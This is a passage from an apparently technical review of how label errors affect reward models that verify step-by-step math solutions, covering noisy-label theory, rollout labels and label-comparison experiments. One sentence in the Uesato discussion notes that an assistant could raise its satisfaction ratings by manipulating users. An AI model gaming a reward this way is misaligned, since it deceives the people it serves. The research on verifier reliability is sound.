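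Unequal error rates can move the right cut-off far from 0.5. Each of the two invented completers in the previous section made one kind of error much more often than the other. If the errors fell at random, a verifier trained on the strong completer's labels would give a certainly mistaken step a score of 0.57, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would pass every step. The right cut-off would be about 0.78. For the weak completer it would be about 0.33, and a verifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject any step less than 86% likely to be sound. Zheng and colleagues choose the cut-off on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, which corrects for this only if the error rates are the same on harder problems, and the audits suggest that they are not.

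Best-of-N selection with an ORM uses only the ranking of solutions, so the cut-off doesn't matter. A PRM that multiplies step scores can rank solutions wrongly, because with the 5% and 30% rates even a step that is certainly sound scores only 0.95. A solution with ten such steps scores 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. A two-step solution with one certainly sound step and one that is only 60% likely to be sound scores higher, at 0.95 × 0.69 ≈ 0.66. Using the minimum step score instead ranks the two correctly.

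### Why more data helps

Random errors shrink the differences a verifier has to detect. If one kind of solution is sound 80% of the time and another 60%, the true difference is 20 points, but with the 5% and 30% error rates, the labeled rates differ by only 13 points. The sampling error of an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller difference takes about $1/(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)^2$ times as many labels. That is 2.4 times as many in this example and 25 times if both error rates are 40%.

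The standard theorem is by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). They change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ be the losses of a score under a positive and a negative label. A solution with a positive label then contributes

$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-\rho_-)\,\ell_1-\rho_+\,\ell_0}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

and one with a negative label contributes the same expression with the two classes swapped. Averaged over the random flips, a sound solution contributes exactly $\ell_1$, as it would with perfect labels. The theorem bounds how far a model trained this way can fall short, on clean labels, of the best model in its class. For the usual model classes this gap shrinks to zero as the data grow. Its main term carries the factor $1/(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)$, which agrees with the estimate above of how much extra data the noise costs.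 On synthetic data with 40% of the labels corrupted, the team's methods still got over 88% of the examples right.

The theorem assumes that the developer knows the rates at which sound and unsound solutions are mislabeled. Labels alone usually can't reveal these rates. Suppose that 60% of the solutions of some kind have positive labels. If the labels are perfect, 60% of these solutions are sound, so the best verdict on a typical one is "sound". If 5% of sound solutions and 30% of unsound ones are mislabeled, only 46% are sound, and the best verdict is "unsound". *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that the best decision rule can't be identified in most problems of this sort. A small set of careful human labels allows a direct estimate of both rates.

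The theory also assumes that the examples are independent. Cobbe and colleagues' 750,000 labels cover only 7,500 problems, and one wrong reference answer would make all 100 labels for its problem unreliable, so the labels provide less information than 750,000 independent ones would. The most important assumption is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the solution is sound or flawed.

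### Errors that depend on the solution

Final-answer labels break this assumption, but often without doing harm. Unsound solutions get positive labels by luck far more often on yes-or-no questions than on numerical ones, so scores on the two kinds of problem are not comparable. A solution to a yes-or-no question that is 40% likely to be sound gets a positive label with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which is higher than for a numerical solution that is 60% likely to be sound. But best-of-N selection compares solutions to the same problem, which all have the same guessing rate, so lucky guesses don't change how they should rank.

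The ranking can also remain correct when error rates vary somewhat within a problem. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that, for a broad class of errors that depend on both the example and its true label, an algorithm that learns to rank well by the noisy labels also learns to rank well by the true ones. Solutions with two cancelling mistakes are a harder case because they always get a positive label, so a verifier that can recognise them will learn to approve them.

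Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Label Noise* (2024), work out what such cases cost. With two classes, they measure how much of the true signal the noisy labels keep for a given example by the ratio

$$M=\max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta-\tfrac12}{\eta-\tfrac12},\;0\right\}$$

$M$ is 1 when the labels are perfect and 0 when the more common noisy label is the wrong one. Suppose $M$ exceeds some value $\kappa$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples. If a learner ignores the noise and fits the labels as given, its error rate exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most about $\varepsilon$ plus a term proportional to $1/(\kappa\sqrt n)$, where $n$ is the number of labels. No learner that sees only the noisy labels can guarantee an excess below $\varepsilon/2$ plus a similar term. More data reduces the second term but not the first.

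This is a worst-case result, and a pretrained language model may do better because it has already learned some mathematics. The upper bound also assumes that the learner finds the best fit to the noisy labels and that its model class contains the best classifier for them. Neither is certain for a large network whose training is stopped early. Still, the theorem explains why, without information from another source, a better loss function can't be relied on to make up for labels that are usually wrong for some kind of step.

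### What rollout labels teach a verifier

Rollout labels are usually wrong for some kinds of step, because they measure something other than correctness. Let $V$ be the probability that the completer reaches the reference answer from a given step. The average soft label for that step is exactly $V$. A hard label is positive with probability

$$1-(1-V)^K$$

where $K$ is the number of continuations. This also rises with $V$, so a verifier that fits either kind of label perfectly will rank steps by the chance of eventual success, with this particular completer. As Xie and colleagues point out, whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. A verifier trained this way is therefore what Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team call a value model.

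The difference matters when a sound step on a hard problem has a lower $V$ than a mistake on an easy one. For example, the completer might succeed 10% of the time from the sound step but repair the mistake 20% of the time.

| Continuations per step | Sound step labelled incorrect | Mistaken step labelled correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 4 | 66% | 59% |
| 8 | 43% | 83% |
| 16 | 19% | 97% |
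| 32 | 3% | 99.9% |

Increasing the number of continuations from 8 to 32 nearly eliminates the error of labeling the sound step wrong, but makes it almost certain that the mistake is labeled correct. The two error rates add up to more than 100% in every row, which is when the ranking reverses. Requiring more successes for a positive label doesn't help either, because with many continuations the mistake also meets any required success rate that the sound step meets.

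On a single problem, a mistake normally lowers the chance of success, so a verifier that has learned $V$ will rank the sound step higher. It can rank steps wrongly when they come from different problems or when the mistake is easy to repair. Using a single cut-off for all problems makes this worse, because the verifier will tend to reject sound steps on hard problems and accept mistakes on easy ones. Ding and colleagues found both kinds of error in the labels themselves.

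### Rollout scores as a sign of reliability

A hard label does not record how many continuations succeeded. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses that number to estimate which positive labels to trust. The paper studies verifiers for problems with images, trained on 3.17 million steps, each with a hard label from 16 continuations.

In their model, $V$ varies from step to step according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters $a$ and $b$. Given $V$, the number of successes $k$ is binomial. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of $V$ after $k$ successes in $K$ tries:

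$$V\mid k\;\sim\;\mathrm{Beta}(a+k,\;b+K-k)$$

They call a positive label unreliable if $V$ is below some cut-off $\tau$, and prove that this always becomes less likely as $k$ rises. For example, if $\tau=25\%$ and every value of $V$ is equally likely before sampling ($a=b=1$), the probability that a positive label is unreliable is 95% with one success in 16, 43% with four and about 1% with eight.

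They also work out how flipped labels affect training. A step that an ideal verifier would be certain about should produce no gradient, meaning no push to change the verifier. If its label might be flipped, the step instead produces a gradient that is pure noise, with an average squared size proportional to the chance of a flip. They assume that every label is equally likely to be flipped, but acknowledge that in practice the chance depends on the step. They use this analysis to choose which solutions to train on.

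"Reliable" here means that the completer is likely to succeed, so the model can't detect a mistake that the completer usually repairs. A low count also doesn't prove that a step is wrong. In the pair above, the sound step will average 1.6 successes in 16 and the mistake 3.2, so the sound step's label will usually look less trustworthy. This fits one of the team's experiments, in which F1 on a human-labelled benchmark fell from 65.1 to 63.0 for one verifier and from 65.6 to 62.7 for another when they required at least three successes for a positive label instead of one. They suggest that the stricter rule mislabelled sound steps on hard problems.

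### Whether outcomes can replace step labels

Step labels made from rollouts have these problems, but step labels are not always necessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a generator can be trained on a fixed set of past solutions without them.

In their setting, each step of a solution earns a reward, and the quality of a solution is the sum. One learner sees every reward, and the other sees only the total. The second learner can look for a reward function whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, and then proceed as if it had seen the step rewards. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average total of a new generator $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the estimate from the fitted rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant,

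$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $m$ the number of solutions and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage measure $C$ is the largest factor by which the new generator takes some step in some state more often than the generator that wrote the data.

$C$ concerns single steps. Suppose the new generator makes a certain choice twice as often as the old one at each of ten steps. If the state doesn't record earlier choices, $C$ is 2, whereas the new generator produces the whole sequence of ten choices $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as often. Earlier analyses relied on the ratio for the whole sequence. The proof avoids it because many different beginnings and endings pass through the same state. If the errors in the fitted rewards varied across the beginnings, they would show up in the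 totals.

This is a large assumption for language models. The state is normally the whole text so far, so the final state contains the entire solution, and few solutions share one. When Jia and colleagues extend the result to a method that trains language models on pairs of better and worse answers, they acknowledge that coverage of steps amounts to coverage of whole solutions if the state is the text. The exponential saving then disappears unless different texts can count as the same state.

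For a given accuracy, the bound requires data in proportion to $H^3$, where $H$ is the number of steps, so going from 5 steps to 20 multiplies the requirement by 64. The result rules out an exponential disadvantage for learning from outcomes but allows a polynomial one that would require much more data in practice. It also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the observed total rewards are correct. Final-answer labels satisfy the second assumption only if a right answer is all that matters.

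The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the first mistake can be found. Step rewards of 1, 0, 0 and of 0, 0, 1 have the same total, so if every solution follows one of these patterns, the totals can't be used to distinguish them. This is harmless when choosing a generator but matters a great deal for a verifier that has to point to the wrong step.

### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

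Jia and colleagues also have a result that applies directly to rollouts. The advantage of a step is the completer's chance of success after the step minus its chance before. They prove that any completer's advantage can serve as a step reward, because the generator that maximises it also maximises the true reward. When the true reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, this follows from adding up the advantages over a solution. The sum is the true reward minus the completer's chance of success at the start, which is the same for every solution to that problem.

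The raw chance of success, which Jia and colleagues call the Q-function, doesn't have this property. Suppose a completer solves a problem half the time from the beginning. In one solution, its chances after the three steps are 0.9, 0.9 and 0, so the answer is wrong. In another, they are 0.5, 0.2 and 1, so the answer is right. The raw chances add up to 1.8 for the wrong solution and 1.7 for the right one. The advantages, which are the changes in the chance at each step, add up to −0.5 for the wrong solution and +0.5 for the right one. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which maximising the raw chances lowers the reward by at least a third of its full range.

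Advantages also work better for the sound step with a 10% chance of success. If the chance was already 10% before that step, its advantage is 0. If the mistake lowered the chance from 60% to 20%, its advantage is −0.4, so the sound step now ranks above the mistake. But a mistake that the completer always repairs still has an advantage near 0. This doesn't matter for the theorem, which is only about reaching the right final answer.

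The theorem also assumes that the developer can estimate the advantage accurately across all the steps that a new generator might write. Each estimate is the difference between two noisy averages, one from before the step and one from after. If each average uses eight continuations and the true chance of success is near one half, the estimate has a standard error of 0.25, so a drop of 0.2 would often go undetected.

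### A claimed advantage for step labels

In a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that step labels do reduce the data needed to train a verifier. Guo claims that for solutions of $n$ steps, a verifier trained on final-answer labels needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as one trained on step labels, or about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps.

Guo notes that the two results could both be true. One concerns training a generator and the other a verifier, and an equivalence "up to polynomial factors" allows a gap of $n/\ln n$, which grows more slowly than $n$.

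The printed proof doesn't establish the gap, however. With $T$ training examples and a constant $d$ that reflects how complex the generators are, the thesis gives these bounds on the two verifiers' errors:

$$\text{step labels: error}\le\frac{d\,n\ln(T/n)}{T}\qquad\text{final answers: error}\ge\frac{d\,n\ln T}{T}$$

Both contain the same factor $n$, so they differ only in the logarithm. With 20 steps and 100,000 examples, the second is 1.35 times the first, far short of 6.7. The longer proof in the appendix shows even less, only that the error with final-answer labels is at least $c/\log T$ times the error with step labels, for some constant $c$. Final-answer labels could still be the better choice under that bound. The constant $d$ is also a problem, because Guo's estimate of it for an 8-billion-parameter model is as high as a billion, which by the thesis's own account makes the bounds uninformative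 for any realistic amount of data.

The gap is also supposed to depend on a condition called chain non-redundancy. In the main text, the condition holds when two generators exist that give the same answers equally often but differ in their intermediate steps. Such a pair almost always exists, for trivial reasons. One generator might write 4 × 6 = 24 where the other writes 6 × 4 = 24, and it is hard to see why this should make final-answer labels less useful. The appendix instead requires each step to contribute information that can't be deduced from earlier steps. Sound mathematical reasoning normally violates this, since each step should follow from earlier ones. A developer therefore can't use the condition to decide whether step labels are worth buying.

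Another weakness of the proof idea is that it relies on how hard it is to find, from final answers alone, the one step where a generator is unusually error-prone. Finding that step would matter for a verifier that has to locate mistakes. But the thesis defines the verifier's task as judging whether a solution reaches the right answer, which is exactly what final-answer labels record.

Guo also reports an experiment on MATH, in which final-answer training needed 4.8 times as many examples as step-label training to reach a verifier error of 15%. The formula predicts a ratio of 5.4 for the average solution length of 14.3 steps. The result is useful evidence that step labels can save data, but it doesn't confirm the formula, because many other formulas would also fit a ratio measured at one average length.

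Wrong step labels would reduce any such saving. Guo multiplies the predicted ratio by $(1-2\rho)^2$ when step labels are wrong at random with probability $\rho$, the same reduction as in the random-error model with equal error rates. At the 6.5% error rate that the thesis assumes for PRM800K, the predicted ratio falls from 5.4 to 4.1. In Xie and colleagues' audit, rollout labels disagreed with human labels on about 35% of steps. At that rate, even a true ratio of 6.7 would fall to 0.6, so training on error-free final-answer labels would take fewer examples than training on the step labels. Real rollout errors aren't random, so they also do damage that more data can't repair, which this calculation leaves out.

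## Experiments that change only the labels

The harm done by real labelling errors depends on which solutions have them, so researchers have to measure it rather than derive it from theory. They can do this by training the same kind of verifier on the same solutions several times, each time with labels from a different source. Few experiments change only the labels. Often the solutions, their number or the training method change too, so a better score may have nothing to do with better labels.

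### Three sets of labels for the same solutions

Lightman and colleagues wanted to know whether step labels train better verifiers than final-answer labels, but they couldn't tell by comparing their best PRM with their best ORM, because the two were trained on different solutions. They trained the PRM on PRM800K, where most solutions end in a wrong answer, and the ORM on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and shared no solutions with the PRM's.

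They therefore ran a smaller experiment, using models pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem, and they trained all the verifiers in each comparison on the same solutions. Human labels for so many solutions would have cost too much, so they used labels from their large PRM, which was trained on PRM800K. They counted a step as incorrect if the large PRM assigned more than a 20% probability to a negative label. They set the threshold low because the large PRM was slightly biased towards rating steps as correct.

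The team made step labels from these judgements, stopping at the first incorrect step. It also used the judgements to give each solution a single label, "correct" only if every step passed. The third set of labels came from checking final answers. The table shows what each set would contain if the large PRM made no mistakes.

| Solution | Step labels from the large PRM | Single label from the large PRM | Final-answer label |
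|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps, right answer | all correct | correct | correct |
| Flawed third step, wrong answer | correct, correct, incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Flawed third step, right answer | correct, correct, incorrect | incorrect | correct |

Lightman and colleagues scored each verifier by best-of-500 accuracy, using three random seeds. Step labels produced the best verifier at every training set size. Single labels from the large PRM worked noticeably better than final-answer labels.

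The gap between the large PRM's single labels and the final-answer labels isolates the harm of false positives, because both verifiers get one label per solution and, in the table, the labels differ only for the flawed solution with the right answer. The verifier trained on final-answer labels did worse, even though the test scored only final answers and the PRM labelled solutions without a reference answer. The gap between step labels and single labels arises because only step labels show where a flawed solution first goes wrong, since both come from the same judgements and contain the same errors.

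The large PRM is an imperfect substitute for people. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. A solution by the GPT-4-based generator counts 5 favourable outcomes out of 30. The correct count is 10, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour that Alice moved. The large PRM accepted the mistake, which a final-answer check would have caught. Errors like this make the measured gap smaller than the true effect of false positives.

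The experiment could also overstate the gap if the large PRM's labels are easier for a small verifier of the same kind to learn than human labels, regardless of accuracy. The large PRM was also trained on solutions from a much stronger generator than the one whose solutions it labelled. The experiment is good evidence that false positives do harm, but the amount of harm might be different with human labels.

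Lightman and colleagues leave readers to decide which whole-solution labels are the fairer baseline for step labels. They lean towards those from the large PRM because they think MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of false positives.

### Right answers with valid and invalid reasoning

False positives are far more common in StrategyQA, the yes-or-no dataset on which GPT-4 accepted the reasoning in only 19% of Llama-2 7B's right answers. Kawabata and Sugawara used it to test what such positives do to a verifier. They built three training sets of 1,318 examples each, with wrong-answer solutions as the negatives in all three, and varied the positives:

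- For invalid positives, they took solutions with a wrong answer and replaced the answer with the right one.
- For unfiltered positives, they took solutions with the right answer, whatever the reasoning, as final-answer labelling does.
- For validated positives, they took solutions with the right answer whose reasoning GPT-4 had accepted.

They then trained a Llama-2 7B verifier on each set. In the test, each verifier chose among five solutions to each question. One had valid reasoning and the right answer, two had invalid reasoning and the right answer, and two had the wrong answer. Random selection would pick the valid solution 20% of the time and a solution with the right answer 60% of the time.

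The verifier trained on invalid positives found the valid solution about as often as it would by chance. The one trained on validated positives did significantly better than the one trained on unfiltered positives. As Kawabata and Sugawara replaced the unfiltered positives with validated ones, a tenth at a time, the verifier found the valid solution more often, but the share of right answers barely changed, so a test that counted only final answers would have missed the improvement.

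These sets differ in more than their labels. GPT-4 read up to 20 solutions per question, and the researchers dropped a question if none passed, so the validated set covers only questions that the generator solved soundly at least once. The invalid positives are also strange, because the reasoning argues for one answer and the solution then gives the other. Training on them could lead a verifier to favor answers that don't follow from the reasoning, and few natural false positives would have that effect. The comparison between unfiltered and validated positives is more realistic, and the gradual replacement makes it more convincing.

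GPT-4 also chose the valid solutions in the test, so training on the validated set may have partly taught the verifier to match GPT-4's preferences. When the researchers read 100 rejected solutions from each of three datasets, they found no error in 3 to 10 of each 100. GPT-4 was sometimes too strict, but not often enough to explain the results.

Validation by GPT-4 requires a stronger model, so Kawabata and Sugawara also developed REPS, a method in which the generator itself picks the positive examples. It starts with eight solutions that reach the right answer to a question. The generator compares them in pairs, and five votes on which solution has the better facts and logic decide each pair. The order of the two solutions alternates between votes because models tend to favour a particular position. Winners meet in the next round until one solution is left, which becomes the positive example.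 This takes seven pairings, or 35 comparisons, per question.

The REPS experiments used StrategyQA, the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge, and DROP, which asks for arithmetic on facts from a passage. They measured answer accuracy by having the verifier choose among five ordinary samples from the generator.

| Dataset | Valid solution found, unfiltered positives | Valid solution found, REPS | Right answer chosen, unfiltered positives | Right answer chosen, REPS |
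|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.9% | 53.1% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| DROP | 36.0% | 40.9% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| StrategyQA | 30.1% | 39.0% | 67.1% | 67.3% |

The gain in finding valid reasoning was smallest on DROP. Kawabata and Sugawara explain that flawed arithmetic rarely gives the right number, so there are fewer false positives to remove. They also compared 100 pairs of solutions chosen by the two verifiers for each dataset, and favoured the REPS verifier's choice in 60% to 63% of them. This makes it less likely that the improvement reflects only GPT-4's preferences.

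Comparing solutions in pairs worked better than having the generator score each one from 1 to 5. With scoring, the resulting verifier found the valid solution for 30.4% of StrategyQA questions, hardly more than with unfiltered positives. But as the researchers increased the number of candidates from 4 to 64 and the number of votes from 3 to 20, the winning solutions became longer and the verifiers became worse. The generator's votes were slightly biased toward long solutions, and repeated rounds amplified this bias, which extra votes can't average out because it is systematic.

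### A verifier that agreed with people more than with its own labels

Verifiers do not always reproduce the errors in their labels. Uesato and colleagues compared their ORM's predictions for 913 steps in 162 GSM8K solutions with two sets of labels. The predictions matched 77% of the final-answer labels, the kind the ORM was trained on, and 85% of human judgements of whether the steps so far were correct.

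A verifier can be more accurate than its training labels because it can learn only the part of them that it can predict from the text. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random and the verifier learns the rest perfectly, it will always be correct but will match its labels only 90% of the time.

Timing could also explain part of the difference. If a solution goes wrong at its fifth step, the final-answer label marks the first step incorrect, but nobody reading only that step could foresee the mistake. A sensible prediction there is "correct", which matches the human label. Timing can't explain why Uesato and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at the final step, where the ORM has the whole solution to judge.

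Their preferred explanation is that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the one given. The ORM's selections support this. Among solutions with the right answer, 11.4% of those picked by majority voting had flawed reasoning, compared with 4.4% of those picked by the ORM, even though its training labels marked every solution with a right answer as correct. The figure for a PRM trained on human step labels was 3.5%, but the annotators disagreed too much for the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% to be meaningful.

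The ORM helped less with a generator that started from a handful of worked examples and was then trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell only from 19.8% to 12.4%. The ORM for this generator was trained on the generator's own solutions, so more of the ORM's positive labels were probably false.

Uesato and colleagues caution against generalising from the 85% figure, which they say may be specific to this domain for two reasons. Working out the answer without the steps may be unusually hard compared with checking the steps. Mathematics also has few spurious solutions, in which wrong steps lead to the right answer. In other domains, bad behaviour may improve the outcome. For example, an assistant could raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. Spurious solutions can be common even in ordinary question answering,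 as in StrategyQA.

The same paper found little difference between label sources when it counted final answers. The ORM's choices were wrong on 14.8% of test problems and the PRM's on 14.1%, a difference of about nine problems out of 1,319. Step labels made by matching intermediate results, as Li and colleagues had proposed, gave an error rate of 15.9%. But the experiment changed more than the labels. The PRM started from the ORM's weights, so it had already benefited from the final-answer labels. The amount of training data also differed. The PRM learned from 1,560 human-labelled solutions and the ORM from 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, or about 683,000 in total. Lightman and colleagues think this difference in scale explains why their own experiment favoured step labels much more clearly. In their data, too, a small number of solutions with step labels did about as well as a large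 number with final-answer labels.

### Errors added on purpose

Another way to change only the labels is to damage good ones by a known amount. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) does this for a method that learns to score steps from one label per solution, assuming that a solution is correct only if all its steps are. The researchers marked some flawed solutions as correct to imitate the false positives in final-answer labels. At a noise rate of 20%, average F1 on ProcessBench fell from 64.3 to 62.0.

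*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reported a much less reassuring result after randomly flipping human step labels in PRM800K. It varied the share of solutions affected and the chance that each step label in them was flipped, then tested how well the verifiers judged whole GSM8K solutions. A PRM that outputs only scores was highly sensitive to the noise, while a generative PRM was more robust. The paper connects this with reports that random label noise can act as a regulariser in mathematics by keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely.

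This sensitivity is consistent with the theory of random label errors, in which more data can make up for the errors. When the set of solutions is fixed, flipping 30% of all step labels has roughly the same effect as cutting the data to a sixth.

The two experiments differ in their training methods, their tests and the kind of error added, so they don't give a general figure for how much label noise a verifier can tolerate. Added errors probably do less harm than real ones at the same rate, because real errors follow patterns that a verifier can learn.

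### Rollouts, a judge and people

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team compared the three main sources of step labels by training four verifiers from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The first used Wang and colleagues' rollout labels. The second used rollout labels the team made for 860,000 solutions of its own, and the third used a 72-billion-parameter judge's labels for those same solutions. The fourth used the human labels in PRM800K. The best-of-8 figures are averages over seven benchmarks.

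| Labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Wang and colleagues' solutions | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, Qwen solutions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge, the same Qwen solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Majority voting without a verifier | | | 66.2% |

Human labels gave the best F1 with the fewest samples. But only the two verifiers trained on the Qwen solutions differ in their labels alone, and of those two, the one trained on judge labels scored 6.4 points higher than the one trained on rollout labels.

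The advantage depends heavily on difficulty. The next table splits the F1 into accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

| Labels | GSM8K, flawed | GSM8K, sound | OlympiadBench, flawed | OlympiadBench, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Wang and colleagues' solutions | 46.4% | 95.9% | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| Rollouts, Qwen solutions | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Judge, the same Qwen solutions | 44.0% | 99.0% | 24.7% | 97.1% |
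| People, PRM800K | 53.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 87.3% |

On grade-school problems, the verifier trained on rollout labels for the Qwen solutions reached an F1 of 74.0, against 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that rollout labels are most accurate on problems that the completer usually solves. On olympiad problems, the same verifier rejected more than half of the sound solutions, as theory predicts for a verifier that has learned to estimate the chance of eventual success. The verifier trained on Wang and colleagues' labels instead passed almost everything. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the contrast, and the two sets differed in both solutions and completers.

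They take the rise in F1 from 28.9 to 40.1 as a sign that more rollout data helps, but their earlier trials make this doubtful. Those trials used at least 3 million solutions, six to eight for each of about 500,000 problems, and reached an F1 of 40.2. If the rise came mainly from the amount of data, tripling it again should have helped. The result looks more like the limit that theory predicts for systematic errors, although the mix of solutions may also have changed.

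In those trials, hard and soft rollout labels gave the same F1. Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed before they marked a step correct. The more successes they required, the worse the verifier did on both tests. This comparison isolates the effect of the labels, since the solutions and continuations stayed the same, and its result agrees with that of the experiment by Li, Huang and colleagues on problems with images.

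The 72-billion-parameter judge scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, while the smaller verifier trained on its labels scored 46.5 and found fewer mistakes on every subset. Some of the 10-point gap between judge labels and human labels may therefore come from the difficulty of learning from the solutions the judge labeled, rather than from labeling errors.

### How much of the human advantage comes from the labels

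PRM800K also differs from the Qwen data in its generator, its problems and its deliberate selection of convincing wrong answers. The 10-point advantage over judge labels could come from any of these differences.

The ideal test would put judge or rollout labels on the solutions in PRM800K and train the same verifier on them. Gadetsky and colleagues come close. They trained two verifiers on these solutions from the same 14-billion-parameter model, one with the human labels and one without them, using the model's own probabilities to locate the first mistake. However, they report ProcessBench scores only for the verifier trained without human labels. Its average F1 is about 48, near the 46.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from judge labels on their own solutions and well below the 56.5 from human labels. This suggests that the higher score depends on the human labels and not just on the solutions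 in PRM800K, but the evidence is weak because the two teams used different base models and training objectives.

Gadetsky and colleagues found no difference on best-of-8 between their verifier with human labels, which averaged 60.0% on three benchmarks, and the one without, which averaged 60.1%. But the test could hardly have shown a difference, since all ten verifiers they ran it on, including several trained on rollout labels, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%.

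The same problem affects the Qwen comparison, where the order was reversed and rollouts beat human labels by 1.0 point on best-of-8. Over two thirds of that difference comes from one of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math, where rollouts scored 41.9% and human labels 37.1%. The human-labelled verifier was slightly ahead on OlympiadBench. Gadetsky and colleagues, using the same generator, saw standard deviations between runs of up to 2.2 points on Minerva Math. The safest reading is that the four verifiers were about equally good at choosing answers, and that none was better than majority voting.

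The ranking also depends on how the step scores are combined. Zhang and colleagues multiplied them, but found that using only the last step's score improves results for verifiers trained on rollouts and worsens them for verifiers trained on judge or human labels. Best-of-8 grades only the final answer, which is one reason its results can differ from those of ProcessBench.

### Better labels for unchanged solutions

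Several teams have since tested whether improving the labels on a fixed set of solutions improves the verifier. Xie and colleagues made rollout labels for 128,000 solutions, then corrected them with a small judge model. The judge flagged continuations that reached the right answer only by going back and fixing the step being labelled, and the team counted those as failures. This removes false positives without changing the solutions.

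| | Original rollout labels | Corrected rollout labels |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average F1 | 30.4 | 44.3 |
| GSM8K, flawed solutions | 33.2% | 55.6% |
| GSM8K, sound solutions | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| OlympiadBench, flawed solutions | 12.6% | 22.5% |
| OlympiadBench, sound solutions | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| Best-of-8, average of four benchmarks | 71.5% | 74.7% |

(The accuracies in the paper actually imply an average F1 of about 47 for the corrected labels, so the printed 44.3 may be an error.)

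Nearly all the improvement was on flawed solutions, as one would expect from removing false positives. The verifier still rejected many sound solutions to olympiad problems, because the correction doesn't fix the labels of correct steps from which the completer fails to reach the right answer.

The improvement is surprisingly large for such a small change in the labels. In the team's audit on PRM800K, the correction raised agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3% of steps, with the same completer and judge. Overall agreement is evidently a poor guide to how useful labels are for training, because a few systematic errors of one kind can harm training more than many errors of other kinds.

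Unlike in the Qwen comparison, best-of-8 accuracy improved along with F1. The original rollout labels left more room for improvement, because the verifier trained on them chose correct answers less often than the generator produced them in a single attempt without sampling (72.7%). With the corrected labels, the verifier still fell short of majority voting, at 75.8%.

*ScalePRM* compares ways of getting labels from a judge. The team collected 64,000 solutions to 8,000 problems and had the same 32-billion-parameter model check them under different conditions. Filtering removed about a thousand solutions in each condition, so the training sets contain nearly the same solutions.

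| How the judge labelled the solutions | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 |
| With the reference answer | 66.4 |
| Sixteen checks, majority vote on the whole solution | 66.6 |
| Sixteen checks, majority vote on each step | 67.5 |

The team also labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Their judgements matched the step-by-step vote on 89% of steps and the single check on 76%. More accurate labels therefore went with a better verifier, although the team that checked the labels also proposed the method. The gain doesn't require a large judge. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the same size as the verifier, voting on each step raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1.

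*ScalePRM* argues that giving the judge the reference answer helped less than voting because it anchors the judge on the outcome. A judge given the answer would approve flawed steps in solutions that reach it and reject sound steps in solutions that don't. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, since it doesn't compare the labels made with the reference answer against the hand-labelled steps. Labels made with the answer still beat those from a single check without it by 2.5 points, so the answer helped overall. Voting over sixteen checks may simply have removed more errors than the reference answer could.

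*FreePRM* (2025) reports an F1 of 53.0 for a verifier trained without step labels, compared with 28.9 for one trained on Wang and colleagues' rollout labels. But its training method is also new, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the labels alone.

Label errors also matter for generative verifiers, where the labels determine which written checks go into the training set. Khalifa and colleagues filtered one pool of checks in two ways. Their usual strict filter kept the 65,000 checks whose verdicts matched the labels on every step. A loose filter kept the 128,000 checks whose last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, regardless of the earlier verdicts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set and used it to guide a step-by-step search for solutions. The model trained on the loosely filtered set was substantially worse. The two sets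 contain different checks, so the experiment changes more than the labels, but the difference in size should have favoured the loose filter.

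## Tests on solutions and problems unlike the training data

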